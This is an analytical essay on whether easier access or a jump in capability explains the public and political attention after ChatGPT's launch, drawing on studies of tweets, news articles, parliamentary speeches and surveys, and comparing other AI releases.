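OpenAI relaxed its rules for developers only shortly before it launched its own chatbot. According to the changelog in OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), from 25 October 2022 developers no longer had to wait for approval after submitting an application, provided it complied with the company's policies. From 9 November they no longer had to register applications at all. ChatGPT launched three weeks later. Without waiting for approval, an outside team could therefore have launched a general chatbot at most 36 days before ChatGPT, and only if the policies of that autumn allowed such a product.

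Cost was another obstacle, which the objection doesn't mention. The largest GPT-3 model cost six cents per 1,000 tokens (pieces of words), according to Towards AI. If a startup had offered a free chatbot built on it, and a million people had each tried ten exchanges of 500 tokens, the bill would have been $300,000, or $100,000 at a third of the price, with no revenue to cover it. OpenAI also had to pay for computing, but not at its own retail price.

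Rules and costs may not fully explain why outside developers built no rival. OpenAI had neither problem and still nearly dropped the project, and developers with complete freedom to build could have lost interest too. Even so, OpenAI's restrictions explain the absence of a rival at least as much as the failure of imagination that Altman's account implies.

In March 2023 Altman's emphasis was different. In The Singju Post's *Transcript of Lex Fridman Podcast with OpenAI CEO Sam Altman on GPT-4*, he names ChatGPT as the moment he would pick from the history of the GPT models. He says the usability of the underlying model mattered, "both the RLHF and the interface to it", rather than the model itself.

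The two accounts conflict less than they seem to. The models Altman had in mind in January had already learned from human feedback, so the interface was the main novelty. But OpenAI had also trained ChatGPT on dialogue, and it's unclear from either account how much that contributed. Both accounts also omit the price, the rules, and OpenAI's shift to addressing the public.

### Availability without exposure

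Some people who had used the older models still learned from ChatGPT what those models could do. One participant in an online discussion about how soon very advanced AI might arrive had tried davinci, text-davinci-002 and, for a few days, text-davinci-003. This person had tried to have ChatGPT-style conversations with GPT-3 but often got incoherent or superficial replies, little better than those of BlenderBot, a much weaker chatbot from Meta. ChatGPT changed this person's mind more than almost any other language model had. After using it and seeing other people's results on Twitter, they decided that GPT-3 had been stronger than it seemed and had needed the right prompt or further training.

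If an interested user could have access for months and still get the wrong impression, we can infer little from the existence of an API about what the public or its institutions had seen. A politician or headteacher in mid-2022 could have tried a GPT-3.5 model for free, but very few would have known that, and fewer would have used it long enough to find out what it did well.

The testimony could also mean that ChatGPT really was better and its users mistook an improvement for a discovery. Another participant in the discussion had given text-davinci-002 puzzles about causes, such as whether a window broken by two rocks thrown at the same time would have broken without the first. The model gave nonsense answers about half the time, while ChatGPT handled such questions well. A third participant later tried two puzzles of this kind on text-davinci-002, text-davinci-003 and the chat model that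 OpenAI sold to developers. All three got one right and one wrong, and the tester concluded that the developers' version was inferior to ChatGPT. Two puzzles, tried twice each, can't settle the matter, but they are a reason not to attribute everything these users learned to the interface.

In a separate discussion, someone who had seen other language models before ChatGPT said that it had barely changed their estimate of when advanced AI would arrive, but had made an early arrival *feel* much more real. For this person, the launch made the prospect more salient but added little new information.

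### From access to salience

Easier access leads to public attention in several steps, starting when people try the model on something they know about. The Computer Things essay collects examples from people without an obvious technical background, who used ChatGPT to summarise invoices, turn meeting notes into a schedule, make an email sound more professional or write a resignation letter. These tasks are not impressive by the standards of AI research, but each user could judge the result without an expert and see at once what it might mean for their own work.

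Some users then post the results. Anyone who doubts a screenshot can repeat the request, so a post both advertises the chatbot and encourages readers to check it. People share failures as well as successes, because confident wrong answers are also entertaining.

Press coverage comes next, and a free page makes it easier. A reporter can test the chatbot on a local school's essay questions without an invitation from the company, and can fill an article with its answers. Readers who missed the screenshots hear about the chatbot this way, and some of them try it. The press also has other reasons to cover a launch, and one study calls ChatGPT's launch a staged media event.

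Finally, a free chat page lets officials and managers try the model themselves. Altman said in January 2023 that he wanted institutions and policy makers "feeling the technology" early. A minister can do that in five minutes on a chat page, but would have needed a briefing if there were only the API. Institutions can also feel the effects when nobody in charge has used the model, as when pupils use ChatGPT for homework and their school has to respond. That requires large numbers of ordinary users, which the API alone had never brought.

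OpenAI took little account of this last effect in its preparations. Sandhini Agarwal, who worked on policy there, told Heaven that the team hadn't considered ChatGPT a completely new risk. The unwanted outputs they found in testing were all things that GPT-3.5, which was already public, also produced. After the launch, more people ran into these faults, and Agarwal said ChatGPT's popularity made many problems the company already knew about "really bubble up and become critical".

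#### A funnel with invented numbers

Modest improvements in access can have a large effect, as a calculation with invented numbers shows. Suppose a million people hear about a model, and each must pass five steps before sharing a result. If 40% of those who reach each step get past it on a page for developers, and 60% do on a chat page, then about 10,000 people will share a result from the developer page and about 78,000 from the chat page.

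| People remaining after each step | Developer page (40% pass) | Chat page (60% pass) |
|---|---|---|
| Realise that the model is for them | 400,000 | 600,000 |
| Complete the sign-up | 160,000 | 360,000 |
| Think of something to type | 64,000 | 216,000 |
| Get an answer that impresses them | 25,600 | 129,600 |
| Share it | 10,240 | 77,760 |

Each of the five steps became only 1.5 times as easy, but together they raise the number of people who share a result by a factor of about 7.6 (1.5⁵).

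Sharing also brings new people into the funnel. Suppose that every shared result reaches 15 people who hadn't heard of the model. With the developer page, about 1% of them go on to share a result themselves, so each sharer produces 0.15 new sharers and the sharing soon dies out. With the chat page, nearly 8% do, so each sharer produces 1.17 new ones and the number grows every round until there are too few newcomers left to reach. A gradual improvement in access can therefore produce a sudden change in attention, much as a gradual fall in errors could on the threshold view.

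In this example, whether the page alone could have caused the shock depends on how many people each shared result reaches. The share of people impressed by an answer depends mostly on the model. Suppose OpenAI had put an older model behind the new page, so that this share stayed at 40%. If each shared result reaches 15 new people, each sharer produces 0.78 new sharers and the excitement dies out. In that case, only the better page and the better model together keep it going. But if each shared result reaches 50 new people, each sharer produces 2.6 new ones, and the excitement spreads even with the older model. Nobody has measured the real rates for either model, so we don't know whether the strong version of the access argument holds.

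The friends and family members who tested a chat model before the launch couldn't have started such a chain, because a colleague who was shown an answer would have had no page on which to try the model.

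## How much did attention and policy debate jump?

In political science, a focusing event is a sudden event that draws public and official attention to an issue. Thomas Birkland wrote about the idea in the 1990s, mainly in relation to disasters. For example, after a train carrying chemicals crashes, a country may start to worry about chemical transport, even though it is no more dangerous than before the crash. ChatGPT's launch could have drawn attention to language models in a similar way, without a sudden change in what they could do.

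*Winning and losing with Artificial Intelligence* (Rauchfleisch, Suarez and colleagues, 2025) treats the launch as a focusing event. It calls the launch "a carefully staged, high-visibility occasion" and describes coordinated announcements across blogs, news media and social platforms. This is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's low-key launch and its staff's modest expectations. The paper presents the staging as theory and doesn't test it. Its description fits January 2023 better, when Microsoft's investment was in the news.

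The disagreement matters because framing would explain much of the attention if the event was staged, while the chatbot and its users would explain more of it if the event was unplanned. The measurements are useful either way, because a focusing event doesn't have to be staged.

### The public

The best evidence that attention rose suddenly is a count of Twitter users that doesn't rely on mentions of ChatGPT. *Public Perception of Generative AI on Twitter* (Miyazaki, Murayama and colleagues, 2023) used a random 10% sample of tweets to count the people who used the hashtags #AI or #ArtificialIntelligence in English each week. The number was steady until about December 2022 and then rose rapidly. Google searches for AI followed the same pattern.

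Some of this activity had little to do with AI. Apart from the names of AI tools, the words most typical of these tweets after the launch included "memecoins" and "binance", a cryptocurrency exchange. Miyazaki and colleagues suspect that promoters were adding a popular hashtag to unrelated posts. The count therefore overstates how many more people were discussing AI, though promoters probably used the hashtag because it had become popular.

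The researchers also followed 3,000 users from 30 occupations for 60 days before and after each person's first tweet about a generative AI tool (one that produces text, images or code). More of them mentioned AI in general afterwards, but their sentiment towards it did not change. The tool may not have caused the extra interest, since someone who has just become curious about AI is likely to tweet about both the tool and AI in general.

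*Linguistic Landscape of Generative AI Perception* (Murayama, Miyazaki and colleagues, 2024) compared ChatGPT with other AI tools using 6.9 million tweets in 14 languages, posted from June 2020, when GPT-3 came out, to 2 May 2023. Nearly two-thirds of the tweets mentioned ChatGPT, although it had existed for only the last five of those 35 months.

| Tool | Tweets | Average per day since release |
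|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 4,376,767 | 28,400 |
| GPT-4 | 452,793 | 9,100 |
| Midjourney (images) | 898,784 | 2,200 to 3,500 |
| Bing Chat | 25,871 | 370 |
| GPT-3 | 371,047 | 350 |

The daily averages are the totals divided by the number of days since release, which favours newer tools because interest usually fades. Midjourney has a range because the two Twitter studies give different release dates. The totals avoid both problems. In five months, ChatGPT drew almost twelve times as many tweets as GPT-3 had in nearly three years, even though GPT-3's total includes tweets from after ChatGPT's launch.

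Relative to the usual volume of tweets in each language, generative AI received the most attention in Chinese, at 1.67 times the English level. This is only weak evidence against the access argument, even though OpenAI did not offer ChatGPT in China. China also blocks Twitter, so people who tweet in Chinese mostly either live elsewhere or get around the block, and they could use ChatGPT much more easily than most people in China.

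ChatGPT's free chat page also encouraged people to share their exchanges on Twitter. Murayama and colleagues extracted 507,714 exchanges from screenshots that users had posted there. Of about 6,500 that they sorted by purpose, 36% were requests for information, 26% asked for a personal or subjective answer, and 22% were business or creative tasks. There is no comparable count for GPT-3, so we can't say how much more often people shared ChatGPT's answers. But half a million exchanges is enough to make it plausible that sharing helped spread interest.

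#### Who joined the conversation, and when

Rauchfleisch and colleagues collected 3.8 million tweets about ChatGPT that 1.6 million people posted between 30 November 2022 and 1 February 2023. About 20% of these people had started tweeting about it within the first 12 days. Those days made up 19% of the period, so newcomers joined at about the same average rate afterwards.

Tweeting about ChatGPT declined from mid-December until the new year, then picked up in January after news of Microsoft's interest and investment and of a paid version. This later rise suggests that the attention was not only initial amazement at a novelty. Neither piece of news gave the public a better model or easier access, so some of January's attention probably came from business news, though the chatbot's popularity was one reason that news was so interesting.

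The discussion also became more critical. Rauchfleisch and colleagues used a language model to classify each tweet's stance towards ChatGPT. Its labels matched a researcher's on 87% of a sample of 500 tweets. Over the whole period, 51% of the tweets were neutral and 31% were positive, which leaves about 18% negative.

People in jobs that require programming tended to join the discussion early. Those in jobs that require a lot of writing joined later and were less likely to be positive. On 10 December, a widely shared tweet about publishing a children's book made with ChatGPT and other AI tools drew angry responses from many writers, editors and art directors. Rauchfleisch and colleagues conclude that opinion became more negative mainly because sceptics like these joined late, and that early enthusiasts had not changed their minds.

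Their evidence for this is that people who joined the discussion later had a less positive stance on average. That fits the explanation, but averaging all of a person's tweets can't show whether early enthusiasts became less positive over time. People may also have used ChatGPT before they first tweeted about it. A novelist, for example, might have tried it in its first week, disliked it, and said nothing until the argument about the children's book.

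Still, if they are right, the framing of a public debate can change without anyone learning anything new about the technology. A wider audience brings in people with different interests, so mass access could have made the debate more critical even if ChatGPT had performed exactly as its first users expected.

How critical the debate was depends on what it is compared with. Murayama and colleagues compared tweets about AI chatbots with ordinary tweets in the same language and found the chatbot tweets more negative in 12 of the 14 languages, all except English and French. Positive tweets about ChatGPT could outnumber negative ones even when the conversation was more negative than usual.

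### News coverage

Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund (2024), in *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI*, collected articles from 18 of the most visited English-language news sites, excluding those that required a subscription. The sites published an average of 132 articles a month that mentioned AI in the six months before ChatGPT's launch, and 842 a month in the six months after. That is a little over six times as many, although the study's abstract describes the rise as tenfold.

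The method probably exaggerates the increase somewhat. The researchers searched Google for articles using the terms "AI", "ChatGPT" and "machine learning". ChatGPT was released on 30 November, so that term could find articles only in the half of the year after its release. The researchers also note signs that Google favours recent pages. Neither problem seems likely to explain a sixfold rise, but both are reasons to treat the figure as approximate.

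Several earlier studies found that coverage of AI had already increased greatly before ChatGPT, starting around 2014 to 2016. In one of them, about 40% of all mentions of AI between 1991 and 2018 appeared in the final year. Another found that coverage declined after 2018. AI was therefore already an established news topic when ChatGPT arrived, although interest had gone up and down.

After the launch, the articles also associated AI more closely with danger and gave more prominence to experts and political leaders. Ryazanov and colleagues don't claim that ChatGPT caused these changes.

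Opinion pages in Sweden changed in a similar direction. For *Setting the AI Agenda*, Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues (2024) searched leading Swedish newspapers from 2000 to October 2023 and found only 74 opinion articles about AI. The number began to rise markedly in January 2023. Articles about near-term risks such as biased data or lost jobs increased most, while those about long-term dangers, including human extinction, increased less.

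Academics wrote 31 of the articles. Politicians wrote 14, and risk wasn't part of the main argument in nine of those. In Sweden, at least, politicians weren't leading the public argument about AI's risks. With so few articles, however, a handful of prolific writers can create a trend. For example, one mathematician wrote all four of the articles on long-term risk that came from mathematics.

#### The crowded spring of 2023

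These press studies compare the months before ChatGPT's launch with the months after it, so an average for the six months after the launch also includes the effects of other events. Bing's chatbot, GPT-4 and Google's chatbot, Bard, all came out in that period. The Future of Life Institute, which works on risks from advanced technology, published an open letter in March calling for a six-month pause in the development of large language models. Italy temporarily banned ChatGPT.

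Even daily data can be hard to interpret in such a busy period. Murayama and colleagues found that sentiment towards AI tools dropped in several languages on 29 March, and they linked this to Italy's ban. But Bruinsma and colleagues give the same date for an article by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on AI risk, that argued for shutting down AI development. The pause letter was also in the news that month. The drop could be a response to any or all of these.

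Some later events were partly consequences of ChatGPT's launch, so subtracting all of them would understate its effect. If Microsoft hurried its Bing chatbot because ChatGPT was popular, the attention to Bing is an indirect effect of ChatGPT. GPT-4 is different because it was already trained and OpenAI would presumably have released it anyway.

A simple before-and-after comparison also leaves out what would have happened without the launch. Image generators such as Midjourney and Stable Diffusion had become popular in 2022, and attention to AI might have kept growing because of them. The weekly Twitter series is much better evidence for the effect of the November launch than a comparison of two half-years, because it shows a long steady period followed by a sharp change in December, before Bing's chatbot, GPT-4 and the pause letter.

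Some of December's interest in AI was probably about Lensa, an app that made AI portraits from users' photos, rather than ChatGPT. Murayama and colleagues found that "lensa" was among the words most typical of tweets in the eleven weeks after ChatGPT's launch.

Attention data would have a more serious limitation even if ChatGPT had been the only AI news of the winter. OpenAI released the conversational model and the free chat page together, so we can't tell from the date of a jump in attention which of them caused it. The data can show that attention jumped, roughly how much, and when the jump began. To choose between capability and access, we need a case in which one changed without the other.

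### Parliaments

*When Politicians Talk AI* (Suter, Ma and colleagues, 2025) analysed speeches from 2014 to 2024 in the US Congress, the European Parliament, the Parliament of Singapore and the Swiss Federal Assembly. Discussion of AI surged in all four after ChatGPT's release, mainly because of concerns about ethics and regulation.

A common shock may have put AI on the agenda in all four legislatures, but they emphasised different things. American politicians stressed defence, while those in Singapore connected AI with economic innovation and worker training. Members of the European Parliament concentrated on ethical governance. Swiss politicians said less about AI and mostly discussed its regulation.

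There is also evidence that the launch changed little in how politicians talked about AI. Anne Goldmann and Sandra Plümer examined the European Parliament's documents from 2020 to 2024, a period that included the adoption of the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence. They found that the Parliament's narratives remained largely unchanged after ChatGPT, according to *How the European Parliament discussed Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a summary from CAIS, the German research institute where Goldmann works. Before and after the launch, the documents presented AI as something governments could control through coordinated regulation, and described some of the people and organisations involved as heroes or beneficiaries.

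This is consistent with the surge that Suter and colleagues found. They measured how much politicians discussed AI and which issues came up, while Goldmann and Plümer studied the stories told in parliamentary documents. Members could have talked about AI much more often while telling much the same story. The European Parliament had been considering the AI Act since 2021, so it already had a settled way of discussing AI when ChatGPT appeared. A legislature new to the subject might have been easier to influence.

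The surge also started from a low base. *Meeting the Coming Wave* (Chueri and Törnberg, 2026) searched 1.5 million speeches from 33 national parliaments for words related to AI, automation and algorithms. These words appeared in 1.06% of speeches in 2023 and 1.70% in the first four months of 2026. The word list was deliberately broad to avoid missing relevant speeches, so the share of speeches actually about AI was probably smaller.

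One per cent isn't negligible for a single technology, given everything else a parliament has to discuss, but it is too small to support the impression that ChatGPT took over politics. Chueri and Törnberg's data start in January 2023, so we can't tell from them how much of the 1.06% was new. If the share had been 0.2% in 2022, for example, it would have grown about fivefold and still be small.

The later increase is also hard to attribute to the launch. Attention to a disaster usually fades with time, but parliamentary attention to AI was higher more than three years after ChatGPT than in its first full year. The subject also changed, as the share of these speeches that linked AI to work rose from 18% in 2023 to 34% in 2026. The launch may have helped to put AI on the agenda, but by 2026 politicians had newer systems to discuss and more experience of using them.

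### Local officials in the United States

Speeches show what politicians choose to discuss, which isn't always what they think. For *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI*, Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) asked elected officials in American counties, towns and cities the same questions in spring 2022 (524 respondents) and spring 2023 (504 respondents).

| Answer | 2022 | 2023 |
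|---|---|---|
| The government should regulate AI (all officials) | 56% | 74% |
| The government should regulate AI (Democrats) | 75% | 84% |
| The government should regulate AI (Republicans) | 43% | 68% |
| AI's overall effect up to 2100 will be positive | 37% | 22% |
| AI's overall effect up to 2100 will be negative | 35% | 55% |

The rise in support for regulation is too large to be sampling error. Among Republicans, support rose from a minority to a majority. But Hatz and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between the survey years in what officials expected AI to do to jobs, surveillance, democracy and other matters between 2025 and 2050. They also found no significant difference in support for any of 15 particular policies, such as stronger antitrust rules or audits of hiring software.

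This might mean that the officials had come to feel that somebody should do something about AI, without changing their minds about what AI would do or which measures would help. One would expect this kind of change when an issue becomes more prominent, because people who constantly hear about a technology may want the government to take charge of it before they have learned much about it.

However, the survey was less able to detect changes in support for specific policies. Every official answered the general question about regulation, but each saw only five of the 15 policies, so about 170 people a year gave an opinion on each one. With samples of that size, support for a policy would have to change by roughly 11 percentage points to stand out from chance, and by more after Hatz and colleagues' correction for testing many questions at once. The survey would probably have detected a jump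 of 18 points, like the one for regulation in general, but it could easily have missed a rise of eight points.

Officials' answers about AI's long-term effects also make it harder to say that expectations stayed the same. In 2022, optimists and pessimists were about equally common, but a year later pessimists outnumbered optimists by more than two to one. This question was part of an experiment within the survey, which makes the change harder to interpret. Still, officials may have grown more worried about AI in general while their answers about particular effects changed too little to detect.

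The surveys are even less informative than the news studies about the November launch in particular. They were a year apart, and Midjourney, Stable Diffusion, ChatGPT, Bing's chatbot, Bard and GPT-4 all came out between them. Each survey also used a different sample of officials, so nobody knows whether any individual changed their mind. Hatz and colleagues acknowledge that they can't rule out other influences.

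Support for regulation is also still an opinion. As evidence of action, Hatz and colleagues cite counts of legislation. The number of AI-related bills in Congress rose from 88 in 2022 to 181 in 2023. State legislators introduced 191 in 2023, more than five times as many as the year before, but only 14 became law that year. Introducing a bill is a fairly easy way for a politician to respond to public concern, so bill counts are closer to a measure of attention than law counts are.

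Across the two surveys, 57% of the local officials thought their government was unlikely to have to make decisions about AI in the next few years, and more than half did not feel well enough informed to make such decisions.

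## What do other AI launches show about access and capability?

OpenAI changed the model and the access on the same day, so we have to use other launches to separate their effects. In some, the public could use a weaker model on a free web page, while in others a company withheld a stronger model or charged for it.

How openly a company releases a model poorly predicts how many people will try it. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) sorts releases into six levels: fully closed, staged, hosted on the developer's own page, available through an API, downloadable, and fully open. On that scale ChatGPT was more closed than GPT-3, because people could reach it only through OpenAI's page, while developers could build GPT-3 into their own software. The scale measures how much outsiders can examine and change a model, which matters for audits and misuse. Public attention depends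 more on how easy a model is to try, and a hosted page is much easier to try than a set of files that needs expensive chips to run.

| Case | Who could use it | Relative capability | Presentation | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LaMDA (Google, 2021–22) | Google staff, later a few testers | Strong at conversation | Research in progress | A short debate about machine sentience |
| DALL·E 2 (OpenAI, 2022) | Waitlist from April, everyone from September | Among the best image generators | Research project, then product | 411,000 tweets in nine months |
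| BlenderBot 3 (Meta, August 2022) | Anyone in the US, free | Weaker than GPT-3.5 | Research demo | Stories about offensive answers |
| Galactica (Meta, November 2022) | Anyone, free, for three days | Fluent but unreliable | Tool for scientists | Criticism, then withdrawal |
| GPT-4 (OpenAI, March 2023) | Subscribers | Clearly stronger than ChatGPT | Major advance | 453,000 tweets in seven weeks |
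| DeepSeek R1 (January 2025) | Anyone, free | Close to paid models | Cheap Chinese rival | Top of the US App Store, fall in chip shares |
| Cryptographic weaknesses (December 2026) | Nobody outside a small circle | Beyond anything published | Official warning | Bitcoin down 29% in four days |

### Two free pages from Meta

Meta put BlenderBot 3 on a public web page in August 2022, almost four months before ChatGPT. Its largest version had 175 billion parameters, as many as GPT-3, and it could search the web. Americans could chat with it for free without any skill at prompting. Reporters soon got it to repeat antisemitic conspiracy theories and to insult Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg. After a few days of such stories, most people forgot about it.

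A free chat page is therefore not enough to cause a shock. This rules out the simplest access argument, but not the strong version, which concerns text-davinci-002, the best model of spring 2022. In conversation, BlenderBot seems to have been closer to a badly prompted GPT-3, so it may show roughly what would have happened if OpenAI had put the original GPT-3 behind a chat page in 2020. Text-davinci-002 might have done much better.

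Meta released Galactica on 15 November 2022, two weeks before ChatGPT, with a web page where anyone could type a request. Meta had trained it on scientific papers, textbooks and encyclopaedias, and promoted it as a tool for summarising research and writing encyclopaedia articles. Scientists quickly posted confident-sounding nonsense it had written, including a history of bears in space, and Meta took the page down after three days.

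ChatGPT also wrote confident nonsense, but people tolerated it, probably in part because OpenAI had presented the chatbot as a research preview with known faults. Meta had offered Galactica for scientific work, where a false reference is a serious matter. Someone who asks a chatbot for a poem about their cat also has no facts to check, whereas a scientist who asks for a literature review will check it and is more likely to find errors.

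I would not attribute all of the difference to framing, though, because human raters had not trained Galactica for conversation, and many of its users may have got worse answers. Galactica's three days online were also a short trial, given that ChatGPT took five days to reach a million users.

### A model that stayed inside Google

Google announced LaMDA, a language model built for conversation, in May 2021, but for more than a year hardly anyone outside the company could talk to it. Solaiman found that Google and its sister company DeepMind kept systems fully closed more often than other developers did. She also notes that a developer who keeps a system closed can choose flattering examples, so outsiders get little idea of what it can do.

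LaMDA still became famous briefly. In June 2022, Google engineer Blake Lemoine told The Washington Post that he believed it was sentient, and he published conversations with it. Newspapers around the world covered the claim. Readers could see the transcripts but couldn't question LaMDA themselves, so they had no way to test whether Lemoine had led it towards the answers he wanted. Google rejected the claim and dismissed him the following month.

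A closed model like LaMDA can attract attention if an insider makes a dramatic enough claim about it. But the debate was about whether LaMDA was conscious, which gave most institutions nothing to respond to. Schools, for example, didn't have to deal with homework written by LaMDA, because pupils couldn't use it.

It is hard to establish whether Google's LaMDA was comparable to ChatGPT and could have caused the shock first if released in 2021. Google's chatbot Bard ran on a lighter version of LaMDA when it opened to the public in March 2023, and reviewers mostly thought it worse than its rivals. But the full model might have impressed them more, and in 2021 they would have had no ChatGPT to compare it with.

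### Image generators

OpenAI gave the public access to its image generator, DALL·E 2, before it gave developers an API, as it later did with ChatGPT. It opened a web page for DALL·E 2 in April 2022, admitted people gradually from a waitlist, and dropped the waitlist in September. The API followed in November.

Murayama and colleagues counted 410,862 tweets about DALL·E up to May 2023, less than a tenth of ChatGPT's total. The count slightly understates interest in DALL·E, because they dated its release to 20 July 2022 and excluded earlier tweets, which leaves out the excitement of that spring. But even together, the five image tools in the study, which include Midjourney and Stable Diffusion, drew just under 2 million tweets, or 45% of ChatGPT's total, and most had been out for longer.

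Access is not the obvious explanation, since by the autumn of 2022 anyone could make pictures with one of these tools at little or no cost. Rauchfleisch and colleagues suggest three other reasons why ChatGPT attracted more discussion:

- more jobs involve writing than making images;
- people find it harder to recognise text written by AI than images made by AI;
- OpenAI's partnership with Microsoft gave ChatGPT business backing and put its abilities into widely used products.

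They offer these as likely reasons but don't test them. The third can't explain the first weeks, which came before Microsoft's new investment and its Bing chatbot. The first seems to me the best explanation for the size of the gap, but it fits neither side of the argument, because how many people have a use for a tool is separate from how able the model is and how easily they can reach it.

The image tool DALL·E mini, later renamed Craiyon, is better evidence for access. Outside developers offered it as a free imitation of DALL·E 2 while most people were still waiting to use the original. Its pictures were crude, with smeared faces, but it required no account, and in June 2022 its results spread widely as jokes. For a few weeks it was arguably better known than DALL·E 2, even though it was the weaker model. Murayama and colleagues found 84,797 tweets about Craiyon, and may have missed many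 that used the old name. This may not apply to chatbots, however, because people can enjoy a bad picture as a joke but have no use for a bad answer to a question about tax.

### GPT-4 for subscribers

GPT-4, which OpenAI released on 14 March 2023, was more capable than GPT-3.5 but harder to access. OpenAI reported that it scored around the top 10% of test takers on a simulated bar exam, while GPT-3.5 had scored around the bottom 10%. At launch, people needed a $20-a-month ChatGPT Plus subscription to use GPT-4 in ChatGPT, and developers had to join a waitlist.

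The fairest comparison between ChatGPT and GPT-4 uses the first weeks after each launch. Rauchfleisch and colleagues collected 3.8 million tweets over ChatGPT's first nine weeks, or about 59,000 a day. Murayama and colleagues found 682,752 tweets about GPT-4 over its first seven weeks, or roughly 13,700 a day, before they removed bots and other noise. ChatGPT therefore drew about four times as many tweets a day, but this ratio is only approximate because the two teams collected tweets differently.

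GPT-4 was a bigger improvement in the model than ChatGPT, but fewer people could use it and it drew less attention, as one would expect if access caused the shock. However, GPT-4 arrived when people were already talking about AI constantly. Some of the surprise had worn off, and many people who discussed GPT-4 probably just wrote "ChatGPT". But ChatGPT had also created an audience for GPT-4, and without that audience, a model for subscribers might have drawn no more notice than GPT-3 did.

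On the day GPT-4 was released, Microsoft confirmed that its Bing chatbot had been running on the model since February. The chatbot was free to people who got through a waitlist, and its model was stronger than ChatGPT's, yet the same Twitter study found only about 26,000 tweets about it. That count probably misses many tweets that called it "Bing" or "Sydney". Even so, a better model with fairly easy access did not produce a second shock of the same size, which suggests that being first mattered a good deal.

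Tweets also don't show who was paying attention. Eight days after GPT-4's release, the Future of Life Institute published a letter asking laboratories to pause training of systems more powerful than GPT-4. The researchers and executives who signed it were concerned about the level of capability, and most of them would have heard about GPT-4 whether or not the public could use it for free.

### DeepSeek's free app

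DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, released its R1 model on 20 January 2025. R1 is a reasoning model, which works through a problem in writing before answering. It scored close to OpenAI's o1, which paying ChatGPT customers could already use, on mathematics and programming tests. DeepSeek offered R1 for free, both in an app and as files to download.

A week later the app was the most downloaded free app in Apple's US store, ahead of ChatGPT. That day, 27 January, shares in Nvidia, the main maker of AI chips, fell 17%. The company lost almost $600 billion in market value, then the largest one-day loss for any company.

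This resembles the view that the ChatGPT shock came mostly from access. The ability already existed, and a free app brought it to a mass audience. Millions of people who had never paid for a reasoning model could now watch one reason through their questions, so the capability they could use did jump, even though the most advanced models had barely improved.

Nvidia's shares fell for a different reason: investors were frightened by how little DeepSeek seemed to have spent. DeepSeek had said that the final training run of V3, the model underlying R1, cost less than $6 million, excluding earlier research and experiments. If good models were that cheap, AI companies might need fewer chips. A free app from an American company that had spent the usual amount would hardly have alarmed Nvidia's shareholders.

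The timing does suggest that access played some part. DeepSeek had published its cost figure in late December, a month before the fall, and had released R1 a week before it. Neither the model nor its price changed during that week, but the app climbed the rankings and drew press attention. The app's popularity may have made investors look at information they already had, or they may have needed the week to work out what R1 implied.

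### Alarm over findings nobody could try

In all these cases, the public could at least read a model's output. But in December 2026, governments and investors reacted to discoveries made by unreleased models, and outsiders could see neither the models nor the discoveries.

The discoveries concerned cryptography, the mathematics that keeps bank logins, messages and other data secure. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) describes how the alarm built up, starting with rumours in late November that AI was close to solving P versus NP, an old mathematical problem with large implications for encryption. On 30 November Anthropic announced that unreleased models had found a theoretical attack on encryption standards designed to withstand quantum computers. Independent cryptographers judged the attack impractical.

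In a joint statement on Wednesday 2 December, the NSA (the US intelligence agency responsible for codes), the cybersecurity agency CISA and the White House cyber office disclosed that AI companies had made discoveries affecting some cryptography in current use. The agencies saw no "immediate and widespread threat". The same day, the NSA urged those who run the government's most sensitive networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to quantum-resistant encryption (Matishak and Martin, *Feds*, 2026). Amazon, Apple, Google, Microsoft and four other companies backed the government's call. A cryptographer quoted in Paoletto's *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat* called such a warning from the NSA "quite rare".

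Markets moved at once. Bitcoin, which relies on cryptography to prove ownership, fell 14% by Thursday, from over $59,000 to about $51,000, according to CBS News' *Bitcoin is tanking amid rising quantum computing risks. Here's why*. Shares in cybersecurity companies surged, according to MarketWatch's *Cybersecurity stocks jump and bitcoin slumps after Big Tech warns* (2026). On Friday evening, bitcoin lost about another 10% in half an hour. Berkowitz's *Crypto collapse wipes out $200 billion in a day* (2026) gives a low of $43,303 on Saturday morning, 29% below Tuesday's peak of $61,243.

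Anthropic and OpenAI publicly confirmed the discoveries only later that Saturday, 5 December, and did so to calm people down. In a joint statement, the companies said that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography protecting the internet (Anthropic, 2026). They did not name the algorithms or publish their methods.

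Outsiders therefore had very little information. The day before, Soghoian (2026) wrote in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* that he understood the experts who knew the details to be sworn to secrecy, and that everyone else was working from "breadcrumbs". Geller (2026) reported in *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* that the experts interviewed saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption, but still advised businesses to change algorithms quickly.

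#### What moved the market?

Bitcoin reached its peak the day after Monday's announcement, which came with published research, and fell after Wednesday's warning, which came with almost no technical detail. So being able to examine a discovery was not what made investors react.

But the two announcements differed in other ways. Monday's attack was impractical and concerned newer standards, which bitcoin doesn't use for its signatures. Wednesday's warning was about cryptography already in use, and came from an agency that knows more about breaking codes than almost anyone. Investors had good reason to take the warning more seriously.

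An earlier case supports the view that the stakes mattered more than access. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described two attacks found with Claude Mythos Preview, a model the company had released only to selected users. One significantly weakened HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme. The other applied to a reduced version of AES, a widely used cipher. Most people couldn't use the model, but they could check at least one result. As *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026) explains, the HAWK attack ran in a few hours against a weaker version of the scheme, so anyone with the code could confirm that it recovered secret keys. But neither attack affected a system in use, so ordinary investors had nothing to fear from them.

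The size of December's fall is a poor measure of how important the discoveries were. Many cryptocurrency investors trade with borrowed money, and lenders force them to sell when prices drop, which pushes prices down further. More than 500,000 traders had faced forced sales by Saturday, according to Berkowitz. The government probably made the fall worse by asking for immediate action and denying an immediate threat on the same day.

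Some of the response was serious preparation rather than panic. Anthropic and OpenAI, the organisations that knew most about the weaknesses, brought forward their own change of encryption from several years away to the first half of 2027, despite the substantial effort involved. The president had already signed an order in June to speed up the transition, but the NSA and its partners attributed the further acceleration to advances in AI.

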